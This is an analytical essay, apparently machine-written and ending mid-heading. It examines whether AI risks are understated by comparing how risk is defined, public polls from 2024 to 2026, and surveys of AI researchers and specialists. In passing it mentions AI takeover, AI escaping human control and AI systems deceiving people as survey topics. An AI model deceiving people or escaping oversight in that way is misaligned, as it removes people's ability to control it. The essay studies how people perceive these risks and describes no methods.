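# Are the Risks of AI Understated? The Evidence from Polls, Forecasts and Outcomes

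## What it means to understate a risk

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud and breaches of privacy, which already hurt people every day, to the possibility that AI systems escape human control or help somebody kill millions. Some people think the world takes the worst of these risks too lightly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, now thinks superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Others think the alarm is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

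The numbers are just as far apart. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Two months earlier Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, in an interview summarised in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

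These claims don't quite contradict each other. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and nobody could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a different claim from everyone dying. Huang was talking about the end of the world. A person could expect a takeover and still agree with Huang about 2030, so it makes little sense to ask whether anyone understates "the risk" without specifying which risk, how large, and by when.

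### Five ways to go too low

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of something that can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. A person can get one part of a triplet badly wrong and the others right.

Likelihood is the obvious part. Somebody says 1% where the evidence supports 10%.

Size is easier to get wrong without noticing, because people use the same word for very different amounts of harm. Catastrophic risk usually means the chance of very large harm, such as a million deaths. Existential risk means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. But thresholds vary between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 AI risks and counted an outcome as catastrophic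 if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. It raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An earlier forecasting tournament, which the paper uses for comparison, set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Two people could therefore quote very different percentages for "catastrophe" from these projects without disagreeing.

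The likelihood of a harm usually depends on the period it covers. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally state a probability per unit of time, but people arguing about AI often leave the unit out. A constant 1% chance per year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, because the chance of avoiding the harm in all ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. A person who correctly expects a harm can also understate the risk by placing it in the 2050s when the evidence points to next year.

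People also understate a risk when they leave it out entirely, even though they have stated no probability that could be too low. Disagreements about which kinds of harm matter don't follow the division between the two camps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI is already doing real damage and that constant talk of extinction, which he calls absurd, has made things worse. On that view, public discussion overstates one risk and neglects several others.

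A government could quote exactly the right probability for a risk and still understate it by spending almost nothing to reduce it. The risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, advises organisations to put in effort in proportion to expected harm. By that standard, a small budget for a large risk understates it. But Saeri and colleagues point out that their ranking leaves out how easy each risk is to reduce, and a sensible government might spend more on a moderate danger it can fix than on a terrible one it can't.

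### Too low compared with what?

People who accuse each other of misjudging AI risk use at least three standards, often without saying which. They compare a statement with what happened later, with the evidence available at the time, or with what the speaker privately believed and did. The same statement can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Later outcomes are the strongest evidence of whether a forecaster understated risks, and they are most informative when there are many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in twenty of the things they call 5% likely should occur. Suppose someone gives each of twenty unrelated harms a 5% chance and none of them happens. That result has a 36% chance if 5% was right, and about a 1% chance if the true figure was 20% each time, so it is decent evidence that the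 forecaster's estimates were not far too low. If there was only one harm and it didn't happen, the corresponding chances are 95% and 80%, which are too close for the outcome to help much in telling whether 5% or 20% was right.

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats prediction and preemption as separate goals for this reason, and says it would be poor form to celebrate foreseeing a train wreck that someone could have averted.

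Outcomes can't tell us much about whether the risk of extinction is understated. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that single result will fit a 10% forecast nearly as well as a 0% one. Humanity's survival so far doesn't help either. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction, so they would see a history of survival even if such disasters were common.

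*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how much survivors can understate a risk when they judge it by their own past. In the model, P is the chance that a catastrophe struck in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the possible histories in which humanity survives, the share that include a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors would put the risk at about 9% when it had been 50%. The share falls towards zero as Q does, because nobody survives a complete extinction to find it in their own history, however likely it was.

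This removes one bad reason for thinking the risk from AI is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for natural disasters by using the ages of planets, and found that there is fewer than one sterilising event per billion years. They add that this bound does not in general cover disasters that become possible only after people develop some technology. A disaster caused by AI would be of this kind.

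Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest forecasting short-run events that might be early signs of the long-run disaster. But the questions with quick, clear answers are often of doubtful relevance. They also propose asking teams of good forecasters to predict each other's median answers, which gives feedback within days. This feedback shows how well a team understands other careful people, who might all be wrong.

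It is fairer to judge a speaker by the evidence available at the time than by the outcome. A person who said 5% about something that then happened may have been reasonable, and a person who said 90% may have been lucky. "Understated" is therefore most useful when it means that a person stated a risk as less likely, smaller, later or narrower than the evidence they had supports. The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to decide what the evidence supported. That is feasible for risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, but may not be for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on world affairs) exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones. After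 hearing the same arguments, the specialists were still more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group had changed the other's views much.

The remaining yardstick is whether companies are candid about what their staff believe. Forlini reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a widely read post that staff there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus thinks the belief is wrong but accepts Coxon's post as evidence that it may be common, though presumably not universal, inside those companies. If Coxon is right, a company that told the public something much milder would be understating the risk as its own staff see it. That would show a lack of candour, not that the belief is true. LeCun, who attributes the belief to "paranoia", could still accept Coxon's account of what the staff think.

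People on both sides can also be suspected of having a motive. Huang said that AI leaders who talk of doomsday must have "ulterior reasons", but the company he ran at the time sells the chips behind much of the industry's expansion. (He has since resigned, as *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored’ to return as CEO* (Gioino, 2026) reported.) An interest on either side is a good reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it doesn't reliably show whether the claim overstates or understates the risk.

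### Which experts?

A writer who reports what "experts say" about AI risk has chosen one of several groups, and the answer can depend on which one. AI researchers build and study the systems, while risk specialists study the harms. Forecasters may know little about either, but others can check their track record. Company staff see unreleased models and internal tests, but they also have jobs, and often shares, that depend on the business. The public makes no claim to technical knowledge, though the specialists Saeri and colleagues questioned judged ordinary users and the general public the most vulnerable to the harms.

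In a small survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine-learning experience whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, so the exact gaps between the groups mean little. More interestingly, the least worried respondents knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Field concludes that advocates need to explain the basic concepts better, but an equally plausible explanation is that people who find the subject silly don't read about it. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

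Each group has its own likely bias. Saeri and colleagues say that their panelists are specialists with no record of accurate prediction, that volunteers for such a study may be more worried than their peers, and that each panelist rated only risks within their own field. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that nobody can have a track record at predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), since it has no precedent. Forecasters have track records on elections and wars, but it is disputed whether that skill carries over to a new technology.

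### What an average can hide

Even within one group, the usual way of reporting opinion can mislead. Suppose 100 experts each estimate the probability of some disaster, and 45 answer 1%, 45 answer 5%, and 10 answer 50%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest, is 5%. The mean is (45 × 1 + 45 × 5 + 10 × 50) / 100, or 7.7%. The ten experts who answered 50% account for 5 of those 7.7 percentage points, about two thirds.

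Changing only what those ten say gives this:

| Answer of the ten | Median | Mean | The ten's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 7.7% | 65% |
| 99% | 5% | 12.6% | 79% |

"Experts say 5%" accurately reports the median in every row. But the rows are very different for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected loss is usually measured as probability multiplied by consequences. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves more than eight million lives in expectation. If the disaster in the example would kill eight billion people, the mean implies 616 million expected deaths, and 400 million of them come from the ten answers of 50%, which a reader who sees only the median wouldn't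 know about.

The mean is the right number for someone who thinks each of the hundred experts is equally likely to be right, but that is a strong assumption. Suppose six of the ten who answered 50% did so because they had no idea and it felt neutral. Without those six, the mean falls from 7.7% to 5.0%. The median is fragile too. If six of the experts who said 5% had said 1%, it would have dropped from 5% to 1%, while the mean would barely have moved.

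In real surveys, high answers can pull the mean well above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Those two figures don't show whether the high answers came from people who had thought hardest about the question or from people who had hardly thought about it. Finding out would require the full spread of answers, and preferably the reasons for them. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel, too, disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes.

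The risks from election deepfakes, chatbots' effects on mental health, job losses and engineered diseases are easier to assess than extinction, because people put warnings or reassurances about each on record and some time has since passed. We can compare who said what beforehand with what has happened since. If people were wrong, we can ask whether they worried too little or too much, and whether they misjudged the chance, the size, the date, the kind of harm or the effort. Sometimes it will be too early to tell.

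## What the public says about AI risk

The American public is far more concerned about AI than AI experts are, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew asked US adults and AI experts whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the public, 51% were more concerned and 11% more excited, compared with 15% and 47% of the experts.

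This question is about the balance of people's feelings, not the size of the risk, so the answers don't settle whether the public takes AI too lightly. An expert who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe could answer "more excited" because they also expect AI to cure diseases, while someone who sees little danger in AI could answer "more concerned" because they have no use for it. Far more experts than members of the public (76% against 24%) thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally.

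The gap between experts and the public was much smaller when Pew asked about particular harms. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were as concerned about bias. The public was much more concerned about job losses and about the loss of human connection (57% against 37%). The difference in the two groups' overall mood therefore probably comes more from their hopes for AI than from their fears.

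Pew's experts were also divided. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Safety researchers were the most worried group in Severin Field's survey, and a pollster who compared only them with the public might well find them more worried than the public.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters began asking in earnest whether AI could end humanity in September 2026, when prominent AI researchers and company heads publicly warned about the technology. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll reached 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to EconoTimes'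 *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose harm from autonomous AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own). More than a third of Americans worry about AI agents, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many of them evidently worry even more about human misuse.

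A Politico poll asked 2,064 US adults how big the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. In response, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The London firm Public First ran the poll online on 13–15 September, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023, their median answer was a 5% chance.

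Public opinion in Britain looks similar. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 29% of all respondents were very concerned.

### What a worried answer is worth

There are several reasons not to read these numbers as showing that most people in both countries fear for humanity's survival.

People can hold almost any belief about the danger and still give a worried answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, because the question doesn't specify a probability or a date. People also tend to go along with an idea an interviewer suggests, even one they have never thought about. And a respondent can be very concerned about AI, war and hospital bills without deciding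 which of them to do something about.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, but its respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. The extra option may not explain the whole difference, because Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives.

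Party politics also shapes the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had access to the same news about AI. It seems more likely that many people on both sides followed politicians they trust than that liberals weighed the news better, and Donald Trump has dismissed the fears. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split from 18–21 September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

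### What people bring up themselves

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, instead measure salience, or how readily a worry comes to mind when nobody has mentioned it. Very few people mention AI when asked this way.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what Americans name as the country's biggest problem. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category that presumably covers much besides AI. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) reports the equivalent for Britain, from interviews with 995 people on 5–11 August. Five of them named AI or technology as the most important issue facing the country, while 24% named immigration and 6% didn't know.

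Asking people for a single answer is a harsh test of concern about AI, but letting them give several doesn't clearly change the result. In December 2025 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, let 1,146 adults list up to five priorities for the government in their own words. The summary in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) includes abortion and women's rights, which only 4% named, but doesn't mention AI. This is weak evidence that few people named AI, because the summary may leave out some answers.

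The open answers are hard to reconcile with the prompted ones. If 17% of Americans are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity and 1% name technology as the top problem, then at least 16 in 17 of the near-certain named something else. This fraction is rough because the figures come from different polls with different samples. Still, a person who truly expected AI to kill everyone soon would surely mention it before everyday concerns such as petrol prices.

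That argument depends on the word "soon", though. Politico's respondents were judging what AI might do eventually, while Gallup's were naming the country's problem now, and someone who is gloomy about AI's eventual effects could sensibly answer Gallup with inflation. Other serious risks also get few mentions. The environment and climate change also got 1% from Gallup in September, as did terrorism. Two people in the Ipsos sample named nuclear weapons, but nobody would infer that Britons consider nuclear war harmless. The open questions show that very few people have AI at the front of their minds, but many more could still be sincerely worried about it.

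When polls list AI among other fears or voting issues, the results fall in between. Chapman University in California surveys Americans each year about their fears, and AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh, both ahead of climate change. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so the September warnings could not have affected the results. In October, AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults about their vote in the midterm elections, and 35% counted AI among the most important issues, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war, EconoTimes reported. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran also led in Gallup's October poll.

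### What moved after the warnings

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If such warnings from insiders could change minds quickly, answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after them should have changed.

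| Measure (US adults) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | "little changed" since March | 53% in September |
| AI is developing too fast (three pollsters) | 63% in February, 71% in May | 64% in October |
| Technology is the top problem (Gallup) | 1% in August | 1% in September |

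The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points from August to September, to its highest level since the series began in March, and made headlines as a record. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin of error on the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

The figures on speed come from different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the February figure, YouGov (2026) gives the May figure, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's October figure. Small differences between them mean little, especially as 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Excluding those respondents would raise Pew's 63% to about 75%. The figures don't show a jump in October, however they are read.

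Gallup's row is less informative than it looks, because the September interviews began around the start of the month and some people will have answered before they heard any warning. AP-NORC's 35% can't show a change without an earlier reading of the same question. Some prompted measures seem to have risen. YouGov described American concern as rising quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes an increase in Britain in the week of the warnings.

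Americans' views of AI had mostly turned negative well before September. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. The share telling Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and has stayed there since. Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52% in a June survey of 3,488 adults, up from 50% a year before. People who were already uneasy may have taken the warnings as confirmation. Others discounted them. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone are saying it as marketing, while about half thought those leaders believe it.

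### Does the public understate the risk?

It is hard to argue that the public underestimates how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 17% were almost certain it would, a far higher likelihood than the typical AI researcher has given. Words like "moderate" don't translate into percentages, so some of the 63% may have meant a quite small chance. But if the public is wrong about the likelihood, the polls give more reason to suspect that it overestimates the risk.

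Polls show public support for doing more about AI risk. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and Politico's respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 48% to 31%. But politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and among those AI comes well behind the cost of living. If the danger is as great as claimed in the September warnings, the public is giving it too low a priority, though the polls can't establish whether the danger is that great.

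It is easier to judge whether people worry about the right AI risks for everyday harms than for catastrophes. In Pew's results, inaccurate information was the experts' most common serious worry, and almost the same share of the public worried about it. The public worried more than the experts about some other harms, such as the loss of human connection, but may not have been wrong, since AI experts aren't necessarily experts on friendship. Pew's results on specific concerns don't cover engineered diseases or loss of control, so they can't be used to tell whether the public would rank those dangers as specialists do. Quinnipiac's respondents put human misuse ahead of autonomous agents, even after weeks of news about AI escaping human control.

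Gary Marcus and others complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned the groups were about catastrophic risks and about present harms such as bias.

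In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe raised readers' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. Across the experiments, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms. Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the comparison is much better evidence of the headlines' effect than a poll taken after a month of heavy news coverage.

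The experiments measured individual readers' concern after they read a few headlines. Even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce readers' concern about other harms, it could still crowd out those harms in legislatures, which may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and in newspapers, which have limited space.

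## What AI researchers say in three large surveys

Three large surveys of people who study AI seem to contradict each other. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The specialists on Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

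The first survey came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and the second from University College London (UCL). The third was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

| | AI Impacts | UCL | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June–July 2024 | September–November 2025 |
| Respondents | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 272 specialists in AI risk |
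| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% | 20% of 826 tracked invitations |
| Main question | How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? | What one thing worries you most? | How likely is each level of harm by 2030? |

None of these surveys used a random sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts offered $50 and kept its invitations vague so that people wouldn't sign up because of the topic, and it found no sign of a large bias in who replied. UCL didn't pay respondents. Its 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of the 99,516 it invited. The Delphi study also accepted volunteers, who could nominate themselves through a public form. Its panel included risk staff from large companies, people from national AI safety institutes and government policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.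 Many of the panelists work on AI risk for a living, unlike most of the AI researchers in the other two surveys.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different group, roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of that group gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance.

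### How the wording moved the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question, so differences in the answers between versions should come mostly from the wording. It also asked nearly all of them a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task.

| What AI Impacts asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
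| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% |

AI Impacts asked one group of researchers about extinction from AI advances in general and another about extinction from losing control of AI. The second group gave higher answers, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to picture.

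The mean answer to the broader question was only 9%. If anything, answers should have been higher than those to the first question, because respondents had to assume that the technology would exist, and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction. But they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas somebody who answers a question about extinction alone doesn't have to lower the probability of any other outcome.

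Adding a 100-year limit hardly changed the answers, and the small drop in the mean could easily be due to chance. Respondents may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

Wording can have far larger effects than these. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some unlikely events. AI researchers are presumably more used to small probabilities, but the way a question is asked affects their answers too. Those asked for the chance of human-level AI arriving by certain dates implied an even chance within 34 years, while those asked for the date by which they saw an even chance implied 17 years.

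O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities was a mistake. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions revealed little about how uncertain and divided the field is. They also point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. The first objection is fair, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that their respondents have no unusual forecasting skill that they know of. The second is weaker, because AI Impacts published the spread of the answers as well as the averages. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction, so the researchers clearly did not agree on 5%.

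These answers, from 2023, are now three years old but apparently still the latest in the series. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Katja Grace wrote in a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. In October 2025, AI Impacts published a blog post defending the survey's methods, but its blog lists no results from the newer survey.

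Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The median answer to the first extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. This would be odd if researchers worked out the danger from their view of AI progress, since a shorter wait leaves less time to make the technology safe. It seems more likely that for many of them 5% is a round number meaning "improbable, but I wouldn't rule it out". An answer that rough is poor evidence that the risk is 5%, and it doesn't show whether researchers understate the risk.

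### Why so few name extinction as their greatest worry

UCL researchers asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was less common than hype (5.1%).

This question measures priority, not probability. Someone can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and name misinformation, because they think extinction very probably won't happen and may see fake videos every week. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities when asked about concern. Of eleven troubling scenarios, they were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

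The Delphi panel's answers also show that a risk's priority can differ widely from its expected severity. When Saeri and colleagues asked every specialist to pick three top concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks, but it ranked 20th for expected severity, as judged by the specialists in that field.

The 3% is still puzzling, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. If researchers firmly believed the 5% and worried in proportion to expected harm, extinction would surely be a much more common answer. Perhaps, like most people, they don't worry that way. Or perhaps they don't firmly believe the 5%, or UCL's respondents would have given a lower figure than AI Impacts' respondents. Nobody can tell from these surveys which explanation is right, because UCL didn't ask for a probability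 and AI Impacts didn't ask for a single greatest worry.

The 3% also depends on how UCL's researchers sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though AI Impacts had put extinction and severe disempowerment in the same question. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count in up to three categories. A researcher who most feared a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic could have been counted under malicious use. Even with these categories combined, extinction isn't the leading worry, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

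O'Donovan and colleagues are right that most researchers worry mainly about what people will do with AI, and they take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". But this doesn't mean researchers think extinction is too unlikely to matter.

The 87%, like Pew's figures on excitement and concern, shows how people weigh the good against the bad, not how large they think the risk is. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

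### Adding up the Delphi panel's catastrophes

For each risk in their own field, the Delphi specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The highest mean for the catastrophic level was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", or AI systems that can do things like deceive people, attack computers or help develop weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next, at 21.0%. Because these are means, comparing them with the 5% median from AI Impacts would be misleading.

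The specialists also gave the headline result for a world in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks, so it is a warning about inaction rather than a plain prediction. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume practical, cost-effective measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%, although none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent of each other, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. That calculation leaves out the other six risks and counts the five most severe as only 10% likely, which is lower than the panel's averages. Using the panel's averages for those five, 10% for the next 13 and 5% for the last six raises the result to about 93%.

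Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. If the 18 risks came in six groups of three that always happened together, and each group had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. If no catastrophe ever happened without the most likely one, it would be 21.5%. That is the minimum, because it is the chance of the most likely catastrophe alone.

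The panel's probabilities add up to about 2.5, which is the average number of risks that would turn catastrophic, however the risks are correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, so that the chance of any catastrophe was only 21.5%, a catastrophe would have to involve about 12 of the 24 risks at once, on average (2.5 / 0.215). Some of this overlap is plausible because the categories themselves overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system helping to make a bioweapon, which belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. People might also blame it on competition between developers and on weak regulation, which are also on the list. But environmental harm and unemployment are unlikely to happen in the same event. Taken at face value, the panel's estimates therefore imply a chance of catastrophe well above 21.5%.

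There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. Only specialists in each risk rated it, between 34 and 163 people per risk, so the combined figure draws on the ratings of different people and may not match what any one of them believes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* offers a rough comparison. In May and June 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If the risk is the same every year, these answers come to about 18% and 22% over five years. Those chances are close to the lowest that the Delphi results allow for a catastrophe, even though the event in this survey might kill only 50 people.

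The two projects measured somewhat different things. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could build up gradually and didn't have to involve deaths or financial losses. The collapse of democracy around the world would count, as would a global loss of privacy. This may explain part of the difference. The Delphi question also covered events far less severe than extinction. A loss of $100 billion is about $12.50 for each person alive, and extinction would kill some 8,000 times as many people as the study's threshold of a million deaths. A specialist could expect a catastrophe of this kind by 2030 and still agree with the typical AI Impacts respondent about extinction.

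The Delphi estimates have an advantage over the others because they set a deadline. By late 2030 it should be fairly clear whether AI has caused deaths or losses on that scale, though people will probably still be arguing about its effects on democracy and privacy.

### Does knowing more about safety raise the estimates?

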